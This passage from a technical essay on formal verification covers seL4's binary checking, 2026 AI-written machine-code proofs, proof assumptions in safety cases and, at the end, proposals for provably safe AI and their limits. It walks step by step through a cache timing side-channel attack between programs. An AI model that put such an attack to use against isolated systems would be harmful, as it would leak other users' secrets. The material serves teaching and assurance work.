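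The proof's model of C can also be wrong even when the compiler follows the C standard. Suppose a programmer guards against overflow by testing whether x + 1 < x for a signed integer x. The standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so GCC may assume it never happens and delete the test. If the formal model lets signed numbers wrap around, the proof describes a program in which the test still works.

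Compiling seL4 with CompCert would close the gap between the verified source and the compiled program. In *A Deep Dive into seL4’s Binary Verification Story*, Spinale (2025), who is rebuilding seL4's binary verification tool, writes that seL4 doesn't use CompCert because the code it produces runs slower than GCC's and its proof uses a different logic and a different model of C from seL4's. CompCert suits projects that start from its model of C. Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026) started from that model in *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, using AI agents to prove parts of liblzma, a widely used decompression library, memory-safe over 1,595 sessions. Anyone who compiles liblzma with GCC still has to trust GCC.

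That leaves two options for code compiled with an ordinary compiler. Engineers can check the compiler's output against the C code, or they can prove the machine code correct without using the C code.

### How seL4 checks the compiler's output

seL4's developers check the output. The method, called translation validation, makes no claim about GCC in general. It tests whether GCC translated this particular kernel correctly, and the C proof then carries over to the binary.

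C and machine code are too different to compare directly, so the tools first translate both into a simple common language. Trustworthy Systems' *Proving compilation correctness* describes the three parts:

1. One tool translates the C code into the common language and proves in Isabelle that the translation is right. It starts from the same formal model of C as the functional-correctness proof.
2. Another tool translates the binary and proves its translation right in HOL4, another proof assistant.
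3. A third tool compares the two results, with help from SMT solvers, which are automatic provers that decide whether a set of conditions can all hold together.

In the common language, each function is a flowchart whose boxes assign values, branch on a condition or call another function. The flowchart ends in either a normal return or an error. The C version goes to the error box wherever the program would break a rule that GCC relies on, for example by overflowing a signed integer or using a misaligned pointer.

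The tool compares the C code and the machine code one function at a time. Roughly, it has to show that if both versions start with matching inputs and equal memory, and the C version doesn't reach an error, then the machine code doesn't reach one either, and both return matching outputs and leave equal memory. Assuming that the C version doesn't reach an error is safe for seL4, because the proofs about the C code show that the kernel never does.

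Take a C function that returns (x + 1) · 3 for an unsigned 32-bit x. GCC might compile it to two instructions, the first adding 2x to x and the second adding 3. The tool gives the solver these conditions, where c is the C result and m the machine's:

x = y,  c = (x + 1) · 3,  m = y + 2y + 3,  c ≠ m

The last condition negates the claim the tool is meant to prove. The solver finds that no 32-bit values satisfy all four conditions, so the results always agree, even when the arithmetic wraps around. If GCC had added 1 instead of 3, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as x = 0, for which c is 3 and m is 1.

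When a function calls another, the tool assumes that the two versions of the called function match, and checks that pair separately. It unrolls loops that run a small fixed number of times. Other loops need a relation between the two versions that holds on every pass. For instance, the C code might count i upwards while the machine code moves a pointer p through an array of four-byte items starting at a. The relation is p = a + 4i, which the tool proves by induction.

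The tool has to guess such relations, but a separate phase checks the guesses, so nobody has to trust them. A language model could also make these guesses safely, since a bad guess would waste time but would not let a wrong result through.

### Which seL4 binaries the check covers

The 2013 work covered every function in the existing C proof, which Sewell and colleagues put at 9,500 lines of C. It left out the assembly routines and the special memory accesses that control hardware. According to Trustworthy Systems, the tool validated all the verified functions on 32-bit Arm at GCC's first optimisation level and many at the second, which changes the code more. Heiser (2021) then announced the same result for 64-bit RISC-V in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*.

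The current position is weaker. In spring 2026, the seL4 Foundation listed binary correctness for only one configuration, a 32-bit Arm board called Sabre Lite. It listed none for RISC-V, 64-bit Arm or x86, and didn't explain why the RISC-V result was missing. The tool had probably fallen behind seL4 and GCC, since Spinale's plan was to catch up on changes to both before extending it to 64-bit Arm and the second optimisation level. By September 2025, the checking phase of the new version was complete, but the phase for guessing loop relations was not. So the confidentiality proof that Proofcraft completed for 64-bit Arm in August 2026 appears to cover the C code but not the compiled program.

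The method also replaces trust in GCC with trust in other software. Isabelle and HOL4 check their own parts, but neither checks the SMT solvers' answers. Sewell, in *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for C*, concedes that the separate results would fit together formally only if they were theorems in a single logic, and that the method relies on translations between tools. This is still better than trusting GCC, because GCC is far larger than these tools and an error in them matters only if it hides a mistake GCC made.

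The formal model of C also matters less once the binary check has succeeded, because both proofs use the same model and it only links them. If the model differs from the C standard somewhere but the binary still matches the model, the binary still follows the specification.

### A theorem about the machine code itself

The other approach leaves the source code out of the theorem. It needs a machine-code semantics, a mathematical definition of what each instruction does to the registers, the memory and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. The RISC-V instruction `lw x5, 8(x10)`, for example, has roughly this definition:

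- Add 8 to the number in register x10 to get an address.
- If the program may read the four bytes at that address, copy them into register x5 and add 4 to the program counter.
- Otherwise, stop with a fault.

A program is then a block of bytes in memory, and running it means applying these definitions repeatedly. The theorem is about those bytes, so it holds whether they came from a C compiler, a Rust compiler or a person writing assembly.

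The proof is longer because compiling discards most of what makes a program understandable. The C expression `buf[i]` is plainly an array access, but it compiles to a load from the sum of two registers, and the proof's author has to establish again that one register holds the start of the array and the other a number below its length. The usual method is to attach an invariant to the start of each function and loop, then show that execution from one of these points always reaches the next with its invariant true.

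An ordinary program also depends on the operating system, which loads it, gives it memory and supplies its input. A model of the process defines what the operating system may return when the program makes a request. The theorem covers every response the model allows, but it may not hold if the real system returns something the model omits. seL4 runs directly on the hardware, so a proof about the kernel needs no such model, though it does need assumptions about how the hardware handles memory and interrupts.

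### Anthropic and Theorem: turning tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem reported machine-code proofs for libraries from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously tests open-source software by fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points in 123 libraries.

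An entry point is a small function that accepts a block of bytes and passes it to the library. Somebody has already written one for each test, and it amounts to a specification: whatever the bytes are, the program should not fail. The team converted the tests into formal statements automatically. In outline, each theorem reads:

for every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled test program exits normally

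A normal exit rules out a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Using existing tests avoids much of the difficulty of writing specifications. All the theorems have the same form, so after studying the general statement and the machine model once, a reviewer needs to read only a short test function for each entry point.

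OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 RISC-V instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq checked them.

### The cJSON case

cJSON is a small C library for reading and writing JSON, a common text format for data. Its public fuzz test uses the first four bytes of the input as switches and treats the rest as JSON text. It parses the text and, if that succeeds, converts the result back into text. If the first switch is on, it also strips the white space from a copy of the input. Then it frees the memory and returns.

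To prove that this program always exits normally, the prover has to consider every input up to the size limit, including text that breaks off halfway through a number and brackets nested thousands deep. The program also has to free its memory without error on each path.

The test also limits what the theorem can cover. It returns immediately if a switch has an invalid value or if the input doesn't end with a zero byte, which C uses to mark the end of a string. The parser therefore never receives text without this marker, so a proof about the test gives no assurance about applications that omit it. The JALR theorem in the SP1 audit had a similar gap, but the restriction here is reasonable because the parser's documented use requires the marker. The test also never calls the functions that applications use to build or edit JSON data.

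The cJSON proof has about 630,000 lines for 391 lines of C, or roughly 1,600 lines of proof per line of code. The original seL4 proof had about 23 lines per line of code and established a much stronger property. Most of the difference probably comes from code outside the 391 lines. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, 630,000 lines would cover about 19,000 instructions, far more than 391 lines of C normally produce. The rest would be the C library and start-up code built into the same binary, including the memory allocation functions. A proof about C source can assume that those functions work.

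Agents also tend to write long proofs, as Paulson found in Isabelle. Somebody may have to pay an agent to repair these 630,000 lines when the library changes.

### Bugs found along the way

OpenNET reports that Claude, while building the proofs, found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow (CVE-2026-56132) in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML. Anthropic says some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

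Finding these bugs is the best evidence that the theorems are worth having. OSS-Fuzz had already tested the same entry points heavily, so proving empty or trivial theorems would be unlikely to expose so many real faults. Where Claude had to fix a bug first, the theorem applies to the repaired library, so users of older versions don't benefit until they update.

### A program that never crashes can still be wrong

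The no-crash theorem would still be true, and much easier to prove, if cJSON's parser were replaced with one that rejects every input, because the fuzz test would return normally each time. A proof of functional correctness would rule this parser out, since a specification of JSON requires a parser to accept valid text and return the right data. For seL4, freedom from crashes follows from functional correctness.

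How much a no-crash theorem proves depends on the test. Some fuzz tests compress a block of data, decompress it and assert that the result equals the original. Because a failed assertion counts as a crash, proving that such a test never crashes also proves that decompression reverses compression. A theorem about a test without assertions rules out little more than memory errors and crashes.

The project also included two attempts at stronger properties. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows RFC 1950, the public document that defines it. This is much closer to what the seL4 team proved, although a person still has to check that the formal version of RFC 1950 matches the English text.

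In the other, Claude wrote a Rust interpreter for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. To check the description, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and according to OpenNET, all the disagreements were known edge cases. This differential testing is strong evidence for the description within the subset that the random programs exercised.

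### What the theorems assume about the machine

The proofs hold within a model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. According to OpenNET, that model leaves out problems caused by several threads running at once, misbehaving hardware and dynamic linking, which loads shared libraries when the program starts instead of building them into the binary.

Most users run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically with glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The team's proofs cover RISC-V programs with musl, a smaller C library, built in, so the theorems mostly don't cover the exact bytes that people run. A bug in the library's own logic would usually appear on every processor, so a RISC-V proof is good indirect evidence about the x86 version. It is much weaker evidence about anything that depends on the processor, the compiler or glibc.

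A proof about C source can expose undefined behaviour that a proof about machine code might miss. Shlyakhtun and colleagues found some in liblzma's handling of empty input because the C model they used forbids it. A machine-code proof of the same code could succeed if the compiler happened to produce harmless instructions, but another compiler, or the next release of the same one, might not.

### AlphaProof Code on Signal's library

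Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code, announced on 10 November 2026, applies the machine-code approach to security. Kohli and Chaudhuri describe the result as a verification of Signal's core cryptographic protections down to machine instructions. This is more ambitious than showing that a program exits normally, because a messaging program can run without errors and still send messages that an outsider can read.

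DeepMind's team chose the security properties, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026). Signal's staff commented on the method. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that the agents, based on the model Gemini Carbon, worked for four weeks on a job that DeepMind says would previously have taken a team of experts years.

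The binary they verified is smaller than the headline suggests. EconoTimes describes it as a harness, a small program that uses part of Signal's library to set up sessions between two people and exchange messages. It excludes other parts of the library, such as group messaging, and the rest of the Signal app, where a fault could expose a message before encryption or after decryption.

People have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics. That is far fewer than the 6.5 million lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's original C code. Many projects can use the same processor semantics, so reviewers can share the work of checking them. DeepMind has published the proof files, so outsiders can examine the properties its team chose.

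To test those properties, the team put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the altered code was insecure. This is much better evidence than a failed attempt to prove the code secure, since such an attempt can also fail on correct code. It shows that the specification rules out both bugs. But with only two cases, both known in advance, the test can't show how many other kinds of mistake the specification would catch.

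### An x86 binary from start to finish

Zellic, a security firm, and its partner V12 have started verifying compiled programs for the processor and C library that most Linux users have. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete run of a 64-bit x86 program with glibc built in, from the moment Linux loads it, through memory allocation, input and output, to its exit.

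Much of the extra difficulty comes from code that runs before the program's own code. During start-up, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. It also picks different versions of common functions for different processors. musl's RISC-V function for comparing two strings has 14 instructions, including four branches, while the version that glibc selected on the team's machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

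The theorem assumes that the processor behaves exactly as that model describes, that Linux doesn't refuse requests for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the process. It also allows the program to crash or get stuck during start-up, as long as it does nothing forbidden. Only runs that reach the program's main function have to end as specified. The project began in mid-September 2026 and published at the end of October, so the result is best read as a demonstration that such proofs are feasible for x86 and glibc.

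### Set beside seL4

| | Property proved | Code covered | Trusted, besides proof checkers | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 with binary check | Functional correctness, plus integrity and confidentiality | 32-bit Arm kernel, about 9,500 lines of C | Processor model, SMT solvers, links between tools, assembly, boot code | About 20 person-years for the original C proof, plus years on security proofs and binary tools |
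| Anthropic and Theorem | Normal exit on inputs under 64 MB | 239 test programs from 123 libraries, on RISC-V | Processor and Linux models, conversion of tests into theorems | Claude wrote the proofs; Anthropic's report has 15 authors |
| AlphaProof Code | Chosen security properties | One test program for two-person messaging | About 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics | Four weeks of agent work, with experts setting the properties |
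| Zellic and V12 | Specified ending for runs that reach the main function | An x86 program with glibc built in | Models of one processor type and of Linux | About six weeks, models with expert guidance |

The ratio of 20 person-years to four weeks doesn't measure the gain from AI, because the seL4 team had to design a specification and build much of its own tooling, while the 2026 projects began with mature proof assistants and decades of research on machine-code semantics. The properties proved differ even more. A no-crash proof needs invariants that keep every pointer valid. seL4's proof of functional correctness needs those too, and must also show that every system call produces a result its specification allows. AlphaProof Code comes closest to seL4 in the kind of property proved, but it covers one use of a library, while the seL4 theorem covers any request user programs may make of the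 kernel.

The gain in proof labour is still large. In the March 2026 benchmark by Rao and colleagues, GPT-5.3-Codex, working without tools, failed on every functional-correctness theorem about machine code. By autumn, agents with tools were completing machine-code proofs hundreds of thousands of lines long, though the tests aren't comparable. The size and tedium of such proofs used to be a strong reason to work on source code, but that reason is no longer decisive.

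Maintenance is a better reason to prove the C source instead. A machine-code theorem applies to one exact binary, so when a compiler update changes the binary, an agent has to repair the proof even if the source is the same. A proof about the C code still holds after the update, and only the translation check has to run again. The checking tool also needs maintenance, and seL4's fell behind both GCC and the kernel.

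Translation validation still makes more sense for seL4, because the C proofs already exist and contain most of what is known about why the kernel works. Agents could help most by updating the binary check for 64-bit Arm and RISC-V. Proving the compiled program directly suits a library that has no source-level proof, or one with a lot of hand-written assembly, which seL4's binary check leaves out.

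## What a checked proof leaves out of a safety argument

A proof about seL4 applies to a formal model of a computer, but patients and pilots depend on an actual machine. A safety case connects the model to the machine through a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers need to know what a proof assumes before they can use it in a safety case.

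### What seL4's proofs assume, and what happens if an assumption fails

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the proof's assumptions and advises readers who doubt the proof to worry about these first, because they are much more likely to cause trouble than the logic or the proof checker.

The proof models a processor that carries out every instruction correctly, but real memory can misbehave. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows, which it has no right to change. If a bit flips in a page table, which tells the hardware what memory each program may use, the program might gain access to the kernel's data while seL4 runs exactly as specified. Heiser says "all bets are off" when hardware misbehaves, and lists radiation and overclocking as other causes.

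**Assembly code.** The Arm version of seL4 has about 340 lines of assembly code, mostly for entering and leaving the kernel. A mistake in this code can let one program read or damage another's data. The seL4 Foundation fixed such a mistake in July 2026. On Arm configurations with virtualisation, including verified ones, the kernel did not save and restore one register when it switched threads, so a carefully timed write by one thread could overwrite the value that another was about to read.

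**Caches.** A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. The TLB, a similar structure, holds recent address translations. The proofs assume that the code managing them is correct and doesn't affect the kernel's behaviour. The same July release fixed a bug, present in every earlier version, that broke this assumption on verified 32-bit Arm configurations. A program could map a page of memory, map and then unmap a page table, and end up with a capability for a page that was no longer mapped. If it then asked the kernel to clean the cache for that page, the kernel faulted and the system crashed.

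The proof begins only after the boot code has run, and refinement holds only if the starting states of the code and its specification correspond. If the boot code left the kernel's records inconsistent, the theorem would not apply to what followed. The safety argument also depends on the firmware that loads the kernel. *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported a fault in the firmware used on most PCs that can bypass Secure Boot, the check that only approved software starts. An attacker who defeats a check like this can start an altered kernel in place of the verified one.

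Page tables, which control virtual memory, can change what the kernel's own memory accesses do. The seL4 proof assumes that memory behaves normally while the kernel runs. The justification is a list of conditions that people worked out themselves. Isabelle checks that the kernel meets these conditions but not that the list is complete. If a condition is missing, the kernel could write somewhere other than where the proof's model of memory puts the data.

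**Direct memory access.** Many devices, including network cards, write to memory without going through the processor, so ordinary page tables don't restrict them. A faulty driver can therefore cause its card to overwrite the kernel by giving it the wrong address, even though the driver itself has no permission to write there. An IOMMU, a hardware unit that restricts devices much as page tables restrict programs, can prevent this if software sets it up correctly. The seL4 Foundation says that drivers for such devices must be verified for the proof to still apply.

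Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who has downloaded seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel. If it is built with the wrong options, no theorem applies. Even with the right options, a careless set-up can leave programs unprotected, because the integrity theorem doesn't protect two programs from each other if they can write to each other's memory. The seL4 Foundation points out that confidentiality holds between scheduling domains, which are groups of threads with their own time slices, but not between threads in the same domain. Some configurations have a verified initialiser that reads a description of the intended access rights and sets up the system to match.

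A developer can also rely on something that nobody proved. Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, reports that seL4's theorems do not establish quite what people would expect from reading its manual. The difference matters to anyone trying to prove an application correct on top of the kernel.

### Timing channels

The best-known gap is that the seL4 proofs don't cover *timing channels*, which can leak secrets through how long things take. Within the kernel, the proofs do rule out *storage channels*, which pass information through something a program can read, such as a memory location or a register.

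A common attack uses the cache. Suppose that a cache has four lines, that program T holds a secret bit, and that program S wants to learn it:

1. S reads enough of its own data to fill all four lines.
2. The kernel switches to T. If the secret bit is 1, T reads some of its own data that lands in line 2; if it is 0, T reads data that lands in line 3.
3. The kernel switches back to S, which reads its data again and times each access.
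4. Line 2 is slow, because T's data pushed out the copy that belonged to S. S concludes that the bit is 1.

Neither program accessed memory it had no right to. The confidentiality theorem compares two runs that differ only in the secret and shows that S observes the same thing in both. In the model, S observes only values, and these are the same in both runs. The delay differs, but *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains that seL4's verification approach has no concept of time.

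Leaving time out of the proof was reasonable. The proof is based on the official description of the processor's instructions, which deliberately omits how long they take so that manufacturers can make later chips faster. The theorem is still true, but it covers less than the word "confidentiality" suggests, because it doesn't rule out leaks through timing. The omission doesn't affect the proofs of functional correctness and integrity.

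Verification didn't protect seL4 from the Meltdown and Spectre attacks, which make a processor access secret data and then recover that data through timing. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences against both on x86.

In *Time Protection*, Ge (2018) proposed a more general defence and built it into an experimental version of seL4. The kernel divides the large shared caches so that no two domains use the same part. When it switches between domains, it resets whatever it can't divide. The reset takes longer if T has written a lot of data, and S could measure the difference, so the kernel then waits until a fixed worst-case time has passed.

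On ordinary x86 and Arm processors this wasn't enough, because some of the state that affects speed can't be reset by any instruction. In *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels*, Buckley, Sison and colleagues (2023) therefore used an open-source RISC-V processor to which other researchers had added a suitable instruction, increasing the chip area by 0.4%. Because a processor may reorder memory accesses, their proof covers every sequence of accesses within a set of addresses that a domain might touch.

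That work was still unfinished in July 2026. It assumes a single processor core and domains that never communicate, and communication is hard to allow safely. Sison gives an example in which domain S may send data to domain T through a shared page, but T may send nothing back. Just by reading the page, T can push other parts of it out of the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own accesses. Closing the leak would need hardware that can clear chosen lines from the large shared cache.

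### Where the bugs in verified systems were

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reviewed and tested three systems that keep data consistent across several machines: IronFleet, Chapar and a server built with Verdi. The study found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, one of which could treat a prover crash as a successful check. The study found no errors in the verified protocols.

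CompCert has a similar record. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report more than 325 bugs across the compilers they tested. Earlier versions of CompCert produced wrong code because of errors in the front end, part of which had no proof at the time. Another fault was in the model of the PowerPC processor, which set no limit on a number that has to fit into 16 bits of an instruction. The assembler rejected the oversized number, so no wrong program resulted. They found no bugs in CompCert's optimising middle stage, although they found bugs in that stage of every other compiler they tested.

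For seL4 itself, the Foundation says that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in verified code since the proof was completed in 2009. It also says that developers have found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out. The maintainers are describing their own product, but their release notes are frank about what went wrong:

| Flaw | Fixed in | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
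| Cache operation crashes the kernel on 32-bit Arm | July 2026 | Assumed code in a verified configuration |
| One thread can overwrite another's register on Arm | July 2026 | Assumed code in verified configurations |
| Virtual machine and its monitor can run their own code in the kernel on x86 | July 2026 | Unverified configuration |
| Wrong records for virtual processors crash the kernel on x86 | November 2025 | Unverified configuration |
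| Null pointer crashes the kernel on multicore Arm with virtualisation | July 2024 | Unverified configuration |

The last two rows come from the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024). The unverified configurations are a rough control group, since many of the same people write them, in the same style and repository. They have had null pointer bugs, bookkeeping errors and a bug that could have let hostile code run in the kernel, all of which are kinds of bug that a proof of functional correctness rules out. The comparison is imperfect because the unverified configurations include multicore and virtualisation code, which is harder to get right than most of the kernel.

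The count of zero, however, excludes failures attributed to the proof's assumptions. When the 32-bit Arm kernel crashed, the maintainers correctly attributed the crash to an assumption, but the operator of a device would still have seen a verified kernel stop working. For a safety case, the useful count includes both defects in the verified code and failures of the proof's assumptions.

Proving a second property helped uncover another flaw. While working on the integrity proof for 64-bit Arm, Alison Felizzi and Ryan Barry independently found that the kernel could undo a legitimate change to a virtual machine's timer. Proofcraft had completed the functional correctness proof for that architecture about a year before the integrity proof, so the specification probably allowed the mistake too.

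AI has made it cheaper to search for flaws in code that has no proof. Release 17.0.0, in the second half of 2026, followed an audit of code that the proofs don't cover, and the seL4 Foundation thanked Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (2026) reports that one automated run on the Linux kernel, which is much larger and unverified, confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user gain greater privileges. The run cost $1.2 million, or under $1,300 per flaw. Attackers can run such searches too. A mistake in 340 lines of assembly used to have some protection because few people were able to find it, and that protection is disappearing.

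### A small safety case

An infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, might run two programs under seL4 on a single-core RISC-V processor. A small control program runs the motor. A network program, much of it third-party code, reports to the nurses' station and receives new prescriptions. The manufacturer doesn't trust the network program.

The top claim might be that the pump, when used as labelled, does not exceed the prescribed rate by more than 10% for longer than a minute. The rest of the argument covers the ways this claim could be false.

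| Hazard | What seL4's proofs support | What else the case needs |
|---|---|---|
| The network program overwrites the controller's memory | The integrity theorem rules it out, given the right access rights | Review of the access rights; tests of boot and cache code on the actual board |
| It uses up the controller's processor time | The kernel follows the fixed domain schedule | Analysis of worst-case running times, and measurements |
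| It sends a dangerous prescription | Nothing, because it is allowed to send prescriptions | Limits enforced by the controller; confirmation by a nurse |
| The network card overwrites the controller's memory | Nothing, because the proof assumes this away | An IOMMU or a verified driver |
| The controller calculates the wrong rate | Nothing about the calculation | Proof or tests of the controller; medical review of its limits |
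| The motor or a memory chip fails | Nothing | A separate hardware cut-off; failure data |

In the first row, the integrity theorem states that a program can't change data without the authority to do so. According to the system description, the network program can affect the controller only through a channel for prescriptions. If the running system matches that description and the assumptions hold, the network program can't alter the controller's code or its stored rate. Each of these conditions becomes a separate claim that needs its own evidence, such as repeated tests of the cache code on the board that the factory will ship.

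Nobody has to read the network program to establish this step, even if that program is an entire Linux system with thousands of faults. Without a trustworthy kernel, the safety case would have to cover every line of that system.

Such designs are most likely to go wrong in the third row. If a prescription arrives with a rate a hundred times too high, the kernel delivers it unchanged. If the controller copies an overlong message into a short buffer, an attacker may take over the controller through a permitted channel, without violating any theorem. The controller's message-handling code therefore needs more attention than anything else in the device, and because it is small, it would be sensible to verify it next.

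seL4's mixed-criticality version would give the manufacturer more flexible control of processor time, but it lacks the integrity theorem that the ordinary RISC-V version has. The ordinary version can give each domain a fixed time slice. Until recently, developers had to compile one permanent schedule into the kernel, but Proofcraft has now verified a way to load a different schedule at run time, for example with longer slices while the system starts up. In either version, a time slice doesn't guarantee that the controller finishes its work. That also requires an upper bound on how long the kernel and the controller can take. Heiser reports that his group recently re-established the analysis that gives this bound for the kernel on open-source RISC-V processors.

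Operating experience can support the safety argument but isn't enough on its own. To show by observation alone that a dangerous failure happens less than once in a billion hours, the manufacturer's pumps would need to run for a combined total of over 100,000 years without one. Experience is better suited to checking the assumptions, because a wrong assumption about a particular board tends to become apparent in use.

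### The helicopter trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this kind of argument in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, the autonomous helicopter that flew with seL4, has a flight computer that keeps it in the air and a mission computer that handles navigation, the camera and the link to the ground. The mission computer originally ran Linux, so a fault anywhere in that software could affect the whole mission.

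*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers changed an existing system in stages. They first put the whole system into a virtual machine on seL4, which by itself added little security. They then split it up, so that untrusted software such as the camera's ran in its own virtual machine, and moved critical functions into small components that run directly on seL4. This let them keep most of the old code and concentrate on the boundaries between the parts.

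The camera software corresponds to the network program in the pump example. DARPA's attackers tried to break out of the Linux side, including during a flight, and failed. Their attempts provided evidence that the integrity theorem can't, because they mostly tested the set-up and the assumptions. The attackers were free to look for a wrongly assigned access right or a carelessly written device driver.

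The trials don't amount to a full safety case for a helicopter. They didn't show that the navigation was right or that the aircraft would survive an engine failure, and the attackers were limited in number and time. Heiser also cites a 2021 challenge at the hacker conference DEF CON, where DARPA invited people to take over a drone protected by seL4 and nobody succeeded. These results are encouraging, but the search tools of 2026 are much stronger, and repeating the trials with them would provide more evidence.

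### How the standards treat a proof

Civil aviation regulators assess software against DO-178C, a 2011 standard. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect of a failure, from "no effect" to "catastrophic", and sets more objectives for the higher levels. Its supplement DO-333 lets a manufacturer meet some of these objectives with formal analysis instead of reviews or tests.

DO-333 sets conditions on the use of proofs that match the gaps in seL4's proofs. The manufacturer must justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false, and must state and justify every assumption. If the proof is about source code, the manufacturer must show by other means that the property still holds in the compiled code. Some tests on the real hardware remain compulsory, however complete the proof is. Airbus had already used proofs of individual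 functions to replace unit tests for some of the A380's software before DO-333 was published (Moy, Ledinot and colleagues, *Testing or Formal Verification*, 2013).

A proof written by a language model should fit into this scheme fairly easily. Aviation rules require a manufacturer to qualify a tool, or show that it is dependable, if the tool replaces a required activity and nobody checks its output. A proof checker checks the model's output, so the manufacturer must qualify the checker rather than the model. If a model writes the specification, a person still needs to review it.

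The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products, has seven assurance levels. The highest requires a formal model of the security policy and a formal description of the design, but it doesn't require a proof that the code follows the design. seL4 has such a proof, so in that respect its evidence goes further than the standard requires. An evaluation also covers things that a proof doesn't, such as the developer's procedures, the user documentation and resistance to attack, so a proved kernel doesn't pass automatically.

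Trustworthy Systems quotes an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line of code for the second-highest evaluation level, or about $8.7 million for a kernel of seL4's size, and argues that this would buy less assurance than the proof. This is true of the code's correctness, but a buyer who needs the certificate will still have to pay for much of the evaluation, and a stronger theorem does not lower the price proportionately.

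### Could AI safety rest on proof?

Some researchers want to extend this kind of assurance from kernels to AI. The word "verified" could then refer to any of three things:

- The software that runs the AI system is correct. The kernel isolates it, the drivers behave, and the program multiplies its matrices properly.
- The function that a trained network computes has a stated property.
- The AI system doesn't cause a certain kind of harm in the world.

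The methods used on seL4 address whether code is correct. A language model can give bad medical advice even if the program running it has no errors, because the advice depends on the model's trained weights and not on the code.

Researchers can prove properties of small neural networks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of 45 networks designed to help drones avoid collisions, such as that a distant and much slower aircraft never triggers certain warnings. Each network had 300 internal units and five inputs. The researchers could write these properties down because each input had a physical meaning, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Nobody knows how to write "helpful but not deceptive" as a condition on the inputs and outputs of a large language model, and current methods couldn't check it at that scale. Even proofs about small networks rely on assumptions.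 *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) showed that rounding in computer arithmetic can invalidate a guarantee derived for exact numbers.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) aim at the third in *Provably Safe Systems*. They propose that powerful AI systems should run only with a proof that they meet human requirements, and that hardware should block anything else. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. Because a proof is much easier to check than to find, people could let an untrusted AI find it. They hope other AI tools will extract the knowledge in a neural network and rewrite it as ordinary code that can be proved correct.

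*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a less absolute version with three parts: a *world model*, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a checkable guarantee. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a proof that the probability of harm in the model is at most ε.

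Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. The threats that matter most, such as an engineered disease or large-scale manipulation, involve biology and human behaviour that nobody can model precisely. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions well enough to predict an outcome. Dickson adds that anyone can recheck a proof about a program, but a person who receives a physical machine with a proof can't tell from the proof whether the machine matches it or whether someone has since altered the machine.

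A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let δ be the probability that the real situation falls outside what the world model allows. Then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

because harm happens either within the model, where the proof limits it to ε, or outside it, where the proof limits nothing. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a hundred, the bound is about one in a hundred. Better provers reduce ε. Only knowledge of the world reduces δ, and no proof checker can confirm an estimate of it.

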